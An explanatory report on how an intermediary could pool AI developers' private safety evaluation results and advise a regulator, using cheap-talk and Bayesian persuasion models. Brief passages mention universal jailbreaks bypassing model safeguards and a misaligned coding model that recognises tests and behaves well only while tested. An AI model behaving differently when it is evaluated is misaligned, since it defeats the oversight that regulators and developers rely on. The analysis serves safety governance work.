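# How an intermediary can pool AI developers' private safety evaluation results and advise a regulator

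## What is reported, who advises and who decides

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for capabilities that might cause harm, or tests how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The companies that build the most capable models run many of these tests themselves and have wide discretion over who sees the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, found that one developer's policy mentions informing governments when a model reaches a critical capability but lets the developer choose what to tell them. Outsiders cannot easily get the missing information themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the information available to outsiders is often misleading and may not reveal major underlying risks.

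A regulator that has to act on such models therefore depends on reports from firms with a stake in its decision. One remedy is an intermediary, a third party that collects reports from several competing developers and advises the regulator according to a known rule. Such pooling already happens on a small scale, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, the evaluation organisation behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Whether developers will be honest with an intermediary depends on what it does with their reports. This is a question for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules make it worthwhile for people to reveal what only they know.

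### The parties and the order of moves

The developers, whom the theoretical literature calls senders, hold evaluation results and choose what to report. The regulator, or receiver, makes the decision but cannot see the results. The intermediary, or mediator, starts with no results of its own. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) models two informed senders, a mediator and a receiver with two possible actions, which is close to the regulatory case. The model idealises the mediator by giving it no interests, whereas a real intermediary that needs the developers' goodwill might have some.

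Events run in this order:

1. The intermediary announces the rule it will apply to the reports and binds itself to that rule.
2. Each developer learns its private information.
3. Each developer sends the intermediary a private report, which may be false.
4. The intermediary applies its rule, which may include a lottery, and sends the regulator a recommendation.
5. The regulator, which knows the rule but has not seen the reports, decides.

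*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) uses nearly the same sequence for competing firms that report to an uninformed mediator. The last two steps differ because the firms receive the recommendations and then act themselves, for instance by setting prices.

Only the intermediary has committed to a rule in advance. The arrangement therefore falls between cheap talk, where a speaker bound by no rule makes claims that carry no penalty and that nobody can check, and Bayesian persuasion, where a disclosure rule fixed in advance applies to the true facts. Arieli and colleagues call this intermediate case mediated cheap talk.

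The regulator wants to approve safe models and refuse unsafe ones, while a developer wants approval. "Approval" can stand for any decision that a good report makes more favourable to the developer, such as granting a licence, imposing lighter duties or ending an investigation.

### Why pool the results, and why developers might shade them

One developer's tests can inform a judgement about another developer's model because the models resemble one another, including in their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give one third. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from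 different companies.

A later study of 38 models also found that models' errors overlap more than chance would produce, though the overlap was about half as strong between the least similar models as between the most similar. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, scored each pair's agreement in error on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured similarity by how much common structure a compression program could find in the two models' raw text. Pairs with the most shared structure averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least averaged 0.086.

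More direct evidence about safeguards comes from *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise states that risks at the level of the foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath many products, are often transferable. A regulator weighing one company's claim that its safeguards hold would want to know what the company's competitors have found. But the more often the models fail in the same ways, the less each additional report adds.

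Developers could share results directly with each other and give the regulator a joint account, but competition law makes them wary of doing so. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it is unclear whether legitimate safety collaboration would break antitrust law, but uncertainty about how enforcers would assess it may be enough to deter companies. Using an intermediary does not by itself remove the antitrust risk. Dai and Merotto give the example of RealPage, whose software combined non-public data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them, and which drew the attention of the US Department of Justice. It therefore matters that the intermediary's advice goes to the regulator and not back to the competing developers.

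The intermediary still has to get honest reports, and developers have several reasons to withhold them. Approval is worth money, so a developer gains by making a bad result look better. Firms in other industries have gamed the tests themselves. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, and smartphones that raise their performance while running common benchmarks. Developers also want to protect their reputations. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) notes that each developer has reason to keep quiet about incidents in its own systems, especially if it cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs, and suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier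 AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which studies arrangements that give outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer, adds the worry that findings will create legal risk.

All of these push a developer to make things look better than they are, but rivalry can push it to make them look worse. If a developer has already fixed a weakness that its competitors have not, it benefits when the regulator believes the weakness is serious and widespread, because the burden of the resulting rules falls on the competitors. Dai and Merotto describe a similar tension among firms in a market, where each firm benefits from learning what the others know but may misstate its own information to influence what they do.

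### Shared facts and own results

How much an intermediary can do about dishonesty depends on who else knows the thing in question.

A shared fact is something that several developers know and the regulator does not. A likely example is whether a certain class of safeguards can be bypassed at all, since the AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards on every system it tested. An own result is something only one developer knows, such as its own model's score on a private test. Own results can differ greatly even where the shared fact is the same. The Institute found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the provider and the type of request. Of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse as the other. FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*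 (2026) that very large gaps between leading developers remain.

When two developers report on a shared fact, such as whether a particular safeguard fails, the intermediary can check their reports against each other. If both developers know the fact and their reports conflict, at least one report is false, although the intermediary cannot tell which. This check does not work when each developer reports its own results, because one may truthfully report a strong safeguard and another a weak one.

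In their formal model, Arieli and colleagues assume that both senders observe the true facts exactly. Dai and Merotto assume in theirs that each firm's private information is statistically independent of every other firm's, so one firm's honest report reveals nothing about what the others know. Actual evaluation results fall between these extremes, because AI models from different developers fail together more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

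### An approval decision in numbers

The *state* is the fact the regulator wants to know, such as whether a model is safe. The *prior* is the probability the regulator gives each state before hearing any message, and the *posterior* is the probability after hearing one. A test result is evidence about the state, not the state itself. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a coding model has a 50% prior probability of being misaligned, and a misaligned model writes insecure code 1% of the time. If the model passes 1,000 tests without a fault, the posterior probability that it is misaligned drops below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned model would pass them all with a probability of only 0.99 to the power 1,000. But if a misaligned model can recognise a test and behave well during it, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, and the posterior stays at 50%.

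To isolate the question of honesty, set testing error aside and let the developer know the state. Its model is safe with probability 1/2 and unsafe with probability 1/2. The payoffs are:

| Decision | Regulator, if the model is safe | Regulator, if the model is unsafe | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +1 | −3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator's posterior probability of safety is q, its average payoff from approval is q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, which is at least zero only when q is 3/4 or more. (The odds and the threshold come from an example in Arieli and colleagues, where a customer considers buying a product that may be good or bad.) If the regulator has only the prior, its average payoff from approval would be −1, so it refuses and both sides get 0.

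A *policy* gives the probability of each regulatory action in each state. Here it consists of two numbers, the probabilities of approval if the model is safe and if it is unsafe. A regulator that could see the state would set the first to 1 and the second to 0. It would approve in half of all cases, and it and the developer would each earn 1/2 on average. No policy does better for the regulator, so this full-information outcome is the benchmark for any reporting scheme.

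A policy is *implementable* if the intermediary can produce it with some rule that meets two conditions. The first, *obedience*, is that the regulator must do at least as well by following each recommendation as by ignoring it. In the example, the probability of safety must be at least 3/4 after a recommendation to approve and at most 3/4 after a recommendation to refuse. If the intermediary always recommended approval, the probability would stay at 1/2 and the regulator would ignore the advice.

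The second condition is *truthful reporting*, also called incentive compatibility, which means that no developer gains by misreporting if the others report honestly. The full-information policy easily satisfies obedience because its recommendation identifies the state, but truthful reporting is harder to satisfy. If a rule just passes on one developer's report, the owner of an unsafe model gets 0 for admitting it is unsafe and 1 for calling it safe.

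Changing the rule can sometimes restore honesty, usually with some loss. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example from trade. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with each value equally likely. A mediator proposes a price halfway between the values they report. A seller with value $0 expects $30 if he is honest. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the low-value buyer but gets $90 from the other, an expected $45, so he lies. Myerson changes the rule so that an eager party (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100) gains less by posing as reluctant. When only one side reports being eager, the sale goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a profit of $20. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether or not he lies. However, in one case out of twelve, a sale that would have benefited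 both sides does not happen.

The example also shows why the reports should be private. If the seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported a high value, he would get $50 by being honest and 5/6 of $80, about $67, by pretending to be reluctant.

### The revelation principle

Developers can report their results in many ways, including questionnaires, graded scales, several rounds of talks and joint hearings. A designer does not have to examine each one. Under the revelation principle, if any reporting scheme achieves an outcome in equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), then a scheme in which developers report honestly to an intermediary and the regulator follows its advice can achieve it too. The designer can therefore rule out a policy by showing that no such honest scheme can produce it.

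Two schemes illustrate the proof. In the first, developers grade their own models from 1 to 10, all add two points, and the regulator, knowing this, subtracts two before deciding. In the second, developers give their true grades to an intermediary, which adds the two points, works out what the regulator would have decided from the inflated grades, and recommends that decision. The outcome is the same. As Myerson explains, a developer that could gain by lying to the intermediary could also have gained by departing from its strategy in the first scheme, which is impossible in equilibrium. The same argument applies to a regulator that could gain by disobeying the recommendation. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) states the result formally for talk through a mediator and for direct talk among the parties.

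The principle helps researchers find out what is possible. In its background paper on mechanism design, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) pointed out that honest one-shot schemes are not meant to describe real institutions. Researchers find the best honest scheme first, then look for a realistic one that achieves the same result. The principle also assumes that reporting takes no effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) constructs a game in which players will send a mediator the first part of what they know but find the whole too burdensome to send, so full honest reporting is never an equilibrium. This is a practical concern for developers with thousands of pages of test logs, though a summary of the facts relevant to the decision would often be enough.

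A more serious difficulty is that a scheme with an honest equilibrium may also have equilibria in which the parties lie. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, constructs a case with two parties who each do worst when one lies and the other does not. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Adding a third permitted message, which every party prefers to a lie, removes the bad equilibrium, and no scheme limited to plain honest reports can do the same. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the parties will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best. Payments can solve the problem when the designer can charge and reward the parties without limit and each party cares only about its own information and money. A scheme then exists whose only equilibrium is honest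 and whose results come as close as desired to those of the original. An intermediary that cannot fine or pay developers has to hope that they do not settle on lying together.

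## Reports without commitment (cheap talk)

The simplest reporting scheme, cheap talk, has no intermediary. The developer in the approval example just tells the regulator whether its model is safe.

### A developer that always wants approval

Suppose the regulator approved more often after hearing a particular message, such as a detailed assurance that the safeguards hold. Developers would send that message whether their model was safe or unsafe, because approval is worth 1 to them in either state. Since the message is equally likely in both states, it gives the regulator no evidence about safety. The probability that the model is safe stays at 1/2, below the 3/4 required for approval, so the regulator refuses.

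More elaborate schemes fail too. Each message leads to some chance of approval, and in both states the developer will send only messages for which that chance is highest. If the highest chance were above zero, the regulator would have to put the probability of safety at 3/4 or more after every message it receives. But the posteriors, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average to the prior of 1/2, so they cannot all be at least 3/4. The chance of approval is therefore zero. The developer might still shift the regulator's belief a little, for example to 0.4 after one message and 0.6 after another, but it cannot change the decision.

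Similarly, in the example from Arieli and colleagues, the seller always wants a sale and the customer never buys. Compared with the full-information outcome, the only loss is that the regulator refuses safe models.

Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every cheap-talk model. Krishna and Morgan (1999) explain why in *A Model of Expertise*. The decision maker is right to ignore messages that carry no information, and no expert can gain by changing a message that will be ignored. Whether a more informative equilibrium also exists depends on the case.

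In the approval example, the developer could report honestly if it also wanted an unsafe model refused. Suppose lawsuits and a damaged reputation changed its payoff from releasing an unsafe model to −1. It would then want the same decision as the regulator in both states, so it would have no reason to lie. If they only cut the payoff from 1 to 0.1, it would still prefer approval, and the regulator would still learn nothing from its report. With two states and a yes-or-no decision, either the developer's interests match the regulator's closely enough for honesty, or its report is uninformative. Partial honesty becomes possible when the decision is a matter of degree.

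### Partly shared interests

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this case. In its best-known version, the state, ω, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here ω can stand for how freely an AI model can safely be released, from closed testing at 0 to unrestricted access at 1. The developer knows ω and sends a message to the regulator, who then chooses a level of access, a.

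The regulator's ideal level is ω and the developer's is ω + b, where b is the developer's bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between a and its own ideal, so the regulator's payoff is −(a − ω)² and the developer's is −(a − ω − b)². A developer with a fragile model wants somewhat more access than the regulator would grant, but not unrestricted release.

Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. If the regulator took the numbers at face value, the developer would report ω + b. If the regulator subtracted b, the developer would add 2b, and so on. An equilibrium can exist if the developer reports only which interval the state lies in. To exaggerate, the developer would then have to claim a higher interval, which may increase access by more than the developer wants.

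Take two intervals, "low" from 0 to a cut-off t and "high" from t to 1. The regulator responds to each message with the middle of the interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For the developer to report honestly on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the state is exactly t. Its ideal level there, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

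The cut-off is above zero only if b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the developer would say "high" in every state, so the only equilibrium is babbling.

The same condition at every cut-off makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only when

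2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.01, seven intervals give 0.84 and eight give 1.12, so seven is the maximum. For b = 0.12, two intervals give 0.48 and three give 1.44, so two is the maximum, with a cut-off at 0.26. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the maximum for four levels of bias. The table adds the regulator's typical error, which is the square root of its average squared error.

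| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.29 |

The intervals are widest at the top, where the developer wants the regulator to place it, so a claim of strength is less precise than an admission of weakness. At b = 0.12, "high" covers 74% of all cases.

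Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the developer learns its results. The regulator's decisions are correct on average, so a biased developer gets no more access on average than it would by being honest, only less accurate decisions. At b = 0.12, its expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the regulator knew the state. The developer would gladly promise honesty in advance, but once it has seen its results it has no reason to keep the promise.

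Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise laboratory studies in which people revealed less as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but often revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. In their own experiment, eight language models played the developer's role and mostly reported the true state plus their bias. When the bias b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A regulator should be cautious about expecting the same from companies, which have lawyers, a lot of money at stake and time to learn what works.

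### Two developers, one question

A regulator may learn more by asking several developers, rather than one, about a fact they all know, depending on the direction of their biases and how it collects their reports.

Krishna and Morgan add a second expert to the Crawford and Sobel model. Both experts know the state exactly, everyone knows both biases, and the experts speak publicly, one after the other. No equilibrium fully reveals the state. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one, since neither has much reason to correct an exaggeration that suits them.

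Consulting a second expert can even increase the decision maker's error. In one of their examples, the experts' biases are 1/40 and 1/9, and an equilibrium that uses both experts has cut-offs at about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.34. With the less biased expert alone, an equilibrium can have cut-offs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. By the measure in the table, the decision maker's typical error is 0.16 with both experts and 0.09 with one.

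If the experts are biased in opposite directions, each has a reason to contradict the other's exaggeration. Together they can reveal the state completely over part of its range, even when neither would reveal anything alone. However, two experts with extreme biases reveal nothing, and an extreme expert who speaks last adds nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the state completely over its whole range when the biases are opposed.

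Having developers report publicly in turn is a poor way to question them when they are biased in the same direction. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considers experts who report privately or simultaneously. If both developers want more access than the regulator does, the regulator can act on whichever report supports less access. Suppose the state is 0.5 and one developer reports it honestly. If the other reports 0.6, the regulator still acts on 0.5. If the other reports 0.4, the regulator grants less access than it would have at 0.5. Neither developer gains by lying, so full revelation is an equilibrium however large the biases are.

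Battaglini does not think a regulator should rely on it, for two reasons. One is that the developers can collude. If both have a bias of 0.12 and agree to report 0.55 when the truth is 0.5, neither wants to report the truth instead, because that would lower its access.

The other reason is that the rule depends on what the regulator believes when reports conflict. Reports never conflict in the equilibrium, so the theory allows the regulator to believe anything if they do. Battaglini instead supposes that each expert has a small chance of observing a wrong value without knowing it. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 then probably mean that one developer made an honest mistake. The regulator cannot tell which, so its best estimate lies between them, at about 0.55. If the developer that reported 0.6 actually observed 0.5, it has gained by exaggerating, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Battaglini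 proves that when the state is a single number and such mistakes are possible, no equilibrium has truthful reports, whatever the direction of the biases. If both biases are also large, there is no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind.

A regulator could get honest reports much more easily if it could commit in advance to a decision that every developer dislikes whenever their reports conflict. But it decides after hearing the reports, and by then it will do whatever looks best. An intermediary can help because it can commit in advance to a rule for comparing reports.

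### Several questions at once

Battaglini's main result is that full revelation becomes much more robust when the decision has two dimensions. Suppose the regulator must set one limit on how widely companies may release a type of model and another on how much the models may do without human supervision. Two developers each know the right value for both limits. Developer A wants wider release than the regulator does but agrees with it about supervision, while developer B wants less supervision but agrees about release. The regulator asks A about supervision and B about release. Each answer affects only the limit on which that developer agrees with the regulator, so neither has a reason to lie.

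Most biases will not divide so neatly, but the regulator can change what it asks each developer. Suppose A wants both limits loosened, release by two units and supervision by one. If the regulator started from the correct limits and loosened release by one unit while tightening supervision by two, A would be worse off, and the opposite change would also hurt it. Along the line formed by these changes, the correct limits are best for both A and the regulator. The regulator therefore uses A's report only to choose a point on such a line, and uses B's report in the same way on a different line. The two lines must cross, so the method fails if the developers' biases point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions. Otherwise it works "even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large", in the words of the article's 2002 version.

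Because the developers answer different questions, their reports cannot contradict each other, and the regulator needs no special beliefs about how to interpret conflicting reports. The equilibrium still holds if the developers make small mistakes in what they observe. With squared losses, it is also robust to collusion, in the sense that no other equilibrium between the two developers makes either better off without making the other worse off. The regulator must know the direction of each developer's bias.

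It also has to be able to act on any combination of answers. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives an example where this is impossible. A policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants more for education and the other more for the military. Following Battaglini's method, the policymaker takes the education figure from the analyst who favours the military, and the military figure from the one who favours education. If the answers are 70% for education and 40% for the military, they add up to more than the budget, and the policymaker again has to decide what to believe when reports conflict. Regulatory limits are bounded too, since nothing is stricter than a ban or looser than no restriction.

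Full revelation is still possible within such bounds if the biases are small, or if some available decision punishes both experts. In the budget case, spending everything on healthcare punishes both analysts, because neither prefers it to the correct budget. If two developers both want looser limits, the strictest limits would punish both. If the biases are large and no such decision exists, full revelation is impossible.

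Punishment also requires the regulator to react drastically to a small disagreement. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider equilibria in which nearly identical observations lead to nearly the same decision. When the possible states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth boundary, no such equilibrium reveals everything, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. The regulator can usually still learn something, provided the biases are not exactly opposed.

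Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, are more optimistic about experts with noisy information. If the range of possible states is large enough, they find equilibria that approach full revelation as the errors shrink. One round of direct talk is enough when experts usually observe the exact truth and occasionally observe something unrelated. When every observation is slightly off, which is closer to how evaluations work, they obtain a similar result with a mediator.

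The questions may also be related. Levy and Razin (2007) point out in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that talk about one dimension often reveals something about another, and they show that this limits communication. If models with weak safeguards against biological misuse also tend to have weak safeguards against hacking, a developer asked about one will consider what its answer implies about the other.

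Even a single developer may be able to report credibly if its report covers several issues. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that, under certain conditions, an expert can credibly rank issues even when it would not be believed about any one of them. The regulator learns nothing from a developer that calls all its safeguards strong, but it might believe the developer about which is weakest, because moving one safeguard up the list moves another down. However, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin) cautions that when the conflict of interest is large enough, informative equilibria with a single speaker disappear if the model's assumptions change slightly.

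### When a regulator can expect shared interests

The interval model applies only when the developer's preferred decision changes with the facts. This is plausible when the regulator chooses among degrees of restriction and the developer would bear much of the cost of an accident. It is also plausible for technical choices, such as which tests to run next, where a wrong answer wastes the developer's time too. Deciding whether a finished model may be sold is much closer to the approval example, because delay is expensive for the developer and much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people.

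With several developers, the direction of their biases also matters. If a shared fact would bring stricter rules for everyone, they will probably all lean towards reassurance, and a second public statement then adds little. A developer that has already fixed the weakness may lean the other way, which makes its testimony worth hearing alongside the others'. But the regulator has to know which way each developer leans. In these models it does, but in practice it would have to infer this from the companies' products and finances.

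The models also assume that lying itself costs the speaker nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and examines what happens when lying is possible but costly. Penalties for false statements to a regulator would make lying costly, but only if someone could later discover the lie.

Most of these models also assume the parties meet only once, whereas developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study an adviser and a decision maker who face a new problem each time. The decision maker's best outcome is possible in equilibrium, but no outcome close to it survives if the two can renegotiate. The efficient equilibria that survive are compromises. In some of them, the adviser tells the truth and the decision maker does not fully exploit it. For a regulator,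 that would mean getting honest reports about weak safeguards by responding to them less strictly than it would like.

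## Disclosure rules fixed in advance (commitment)

A developer that wants approval regardless of how safe its model is cannot persuade the regulator with cheap talk, but it may succeed if it fixes a disclosure rule before it knows the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a sender can gain this way. In the paper's model, the sender chooses a test, the receiver sees which test it chose, and the sender must report the outcome truthfully, so the sender can influence the receiver only by choosing how much the test can reveal.

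"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

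### The developer's best rule

In the approval example, the regulator starts with a 1/2 probability that the model is safe and approves at 3/4 or more. As with cheap talk, the posteriors must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, because some disclosure rule exists for any posteriors that meet it. The developer can therefore choose the posteriors it wants, subject to that restriction, and then work out the rule.

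The best choice can be read off a graph with the regulator's posterior on the horizontal axis and the developer's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 below 3/4 and 1 from 3/4 upwards. If a rule leads to two posteriors, the developer's average payoff is the height of the straight line joining those two points on the graph, measured at the prior. The highest payoffs that such lines can reach form the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here it rises linearly from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 3/4, and is flat after that. At the prior of 1/2, its height is 2/3.

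The ends of the line give the two posteriors, 0 and 3/4. For them to average 1/2, the regulator must reach 3/4 two thirds of the time. Under the rule that does this, the intermediary always recommends approval if the model is safe, and recommends it with probability 1/3 if the model is unsafe. Out of 300 models, the intermediary recommends approving all 150 safe ones and 50 of the 150 unsafe ones. Three quarters of the 200 recommended models are safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them.

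The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Disclosure rule | Approval if safe | Approval if unsafe | Share of models approved | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's best rule | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A stricter rule | 1 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the developer's best rule, the regulator gains 1 from each of the 150 safe models and loses 3 on each of the 50 unsafe ones, so its average payoff is 0. It would do equally well by refusing every model without hearing the messages. Commitment makes the messages credible, so the regulator forms correct beliefs and changes its decisions, but the developer gets all the benefit.

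A more cautious regulator gets more information but no higher payoff. If the regulator lost 9 instead of 3 by approving an unsafe model, it would require a probability of safety of at least 9/10 to approve, and the developer would let through only one unsafe model in nine. The regulator's average payoff would still be 0. If the regulator starts out optimistic, the developer prefers to disclose nothing. At a prior of 0.8, the regulator approves every model without a test and gets an average payoff of 0.2, whereas full disclosure would give it 0.8.

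The regulator does much better when it chooses among degrees of access and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender whenever its payoff, plotted against the receiver's beliefs, curves upwards. The interval model of cheap talk has this property whatever the developer's bias, because vague reports don't increase the developer's access on average. A developer that could commit would therefore disclose everything, and the regulator would make no errors. This means the developer's commitment helps the regulator most when restrictions are graded, and least when a single threshold separates approval from refusal.

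Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than it can get with full commitment. In the example, no intermediary can raise the approval rate above 2/3, however it uses the reports.

### Who is bound, and what holds them to it

The developer can bind itself by registering a test in advance and promising to publish the outcome. It can let a third of unsafe models through by limiting the length of the test, without using a lottery. Suppose an outside team could eventually break any weak safeguard but breaks only two thirds of them within 100 hours. A 100-hour test then passes every strong safeguard and a third of the weak ones.

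Several institutions already hold senders to such promises. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who hides material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance.

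When a model fails, the developer has a reason to break its promise, since publishing the failure gives it 0 and reporting a pass would give it 1. Suppose the developer can hide the result but cannot forge it, and the regulator knows which test the developer ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are then the same as under full commitment, even without a promise to publish, because the regulator treats silence as a failure. Once the developer has used its best rule, it also gains nothing from further tests, because the regulator is certain that the model is unsafe after a failure and already approves it after a pass.

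The requirements to enforce are therefore that the results are genuine and that the registered test is the first one. The second may be hard to enforce because a developer can try most safety tests privately and register only those it expects to pass, whereas a large drug trial is difficult to run in secret.

An intermediary can also make the promise, by fixing a rule for how it will use developers' reports, but those reports may be false. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study how much of the benefit of commitment is lost as a result, for a single sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. In the approval example, all of it is lost. Under the developer's best rule, a developer with an unsafe model would be approved with probability 1/3 if it told the truth and with certainty if it claimed the model was safe. To remove the incentive to lie,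 the intermediary would have to recommend approval equally often after either report, and the regulator would then ignore its recommendations.

Corrao and Dai find that the sender's payoff must be uncorrelated with the receiver's posterior belief for reporting to be honest. An intermediary can improve on cheap talk only if a more favourable belief sometimes hurts the sender. They illustrate this with a seller whose laptop suits either designers or gamers. Suppose there are three possible buyers, two designers and a gamer, who all think the laptop suits gamers with probability 1/6. Each buys if they think the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. The seller can sell two laptops on average by talking to buyers directly. A platform that could check the facts would raise this to 2.5.

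A platform that has to rely on the seller's report can reach an average of 2.25 sales. If the seller reports a designer's laptop, the platform reveals this with probability 3/4, and two people buy. Otherwise it sends a vague message, and all three buy. If the seller reports a gamer's laptop, the platform sends the vague message with probability 5/8, and all three buy. Otherwise it reveals the report, and only the gamer buys. Both reports lead to the same average sales, so the seller has no reason to lie.

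This arrangement depends on the platform sometimes sending a message that hurts the seller. After receiving the report, a platform that wants the seller's business would rather send the vague message. If it always did so after a gamer report, every seller would claim to have a gamer's laptop. An intermediary between developers and a regulator faces similar pressure if it depends on the developers for funding or access. A contract could forbid departures from the rule, or the intermediary could hand the decision to software that outsiders inspect beforehand. If the rule includes a lottery, outsiders cannot tell from a single case whether the intermediary followed it.

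The regulator can promise in advance how it will respond to test results. Gao and Luo (2023), in *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games*, examine a receiver that commits to a response before senders choose their tests. In the approval example, the regulator could promise to approve only models it is certain are safe. A test that leaves any doubt is then useless to the developer, so the developer chooses one that reveals everything. The regulator's average payoff rises from 0 to 1/2, the full-information benchmark.

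Real safety tests can't make the regulator certain that a model is safe, but a weaker promise would give it much of the same benefit. If the regulator promised to approve a model only when the probability that it is safe is at least 0.95, the developer's best disclosure rule would let through one in 19 unsafe models, and the regulator's average payoff would be about 0.42.

When a model falls just short of the threshold, the regulator would like to make an exception, because at a probability of 0.9 approval is worth 0.6 to it and refusal is worth nothing. A developer that expects exceptions will go back to aiming for 3/4. Putting the threshold into law would make exceptions harder. Regulators in other fields do announce rules early. Gao and Luo mention the US Federal Communications Commission, which publishes its auction procedures months ahead. They also show that, even when the receiver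 commits in advance, it can count on its full-information payoff only if the sender's least-favoured outcome is the same in every state, as refusal is here. In their model of pollution audits, the best design for the regulator draws no information from the firms.

### Several developers with fixed rules

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition among committed senders can increase or decrease the information they reveal. The paper identifies a condition on the available tests under which competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each sender must be able to change its own test to add any information that the senders could jointly provide, while the other tests stay the same.

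The condition holds in their companion article, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017). Senders in that model start with no private information and can choose any test, including one that depends on the results of the others' tests. No sender can remove information that another has provided. An outcome is therefore stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

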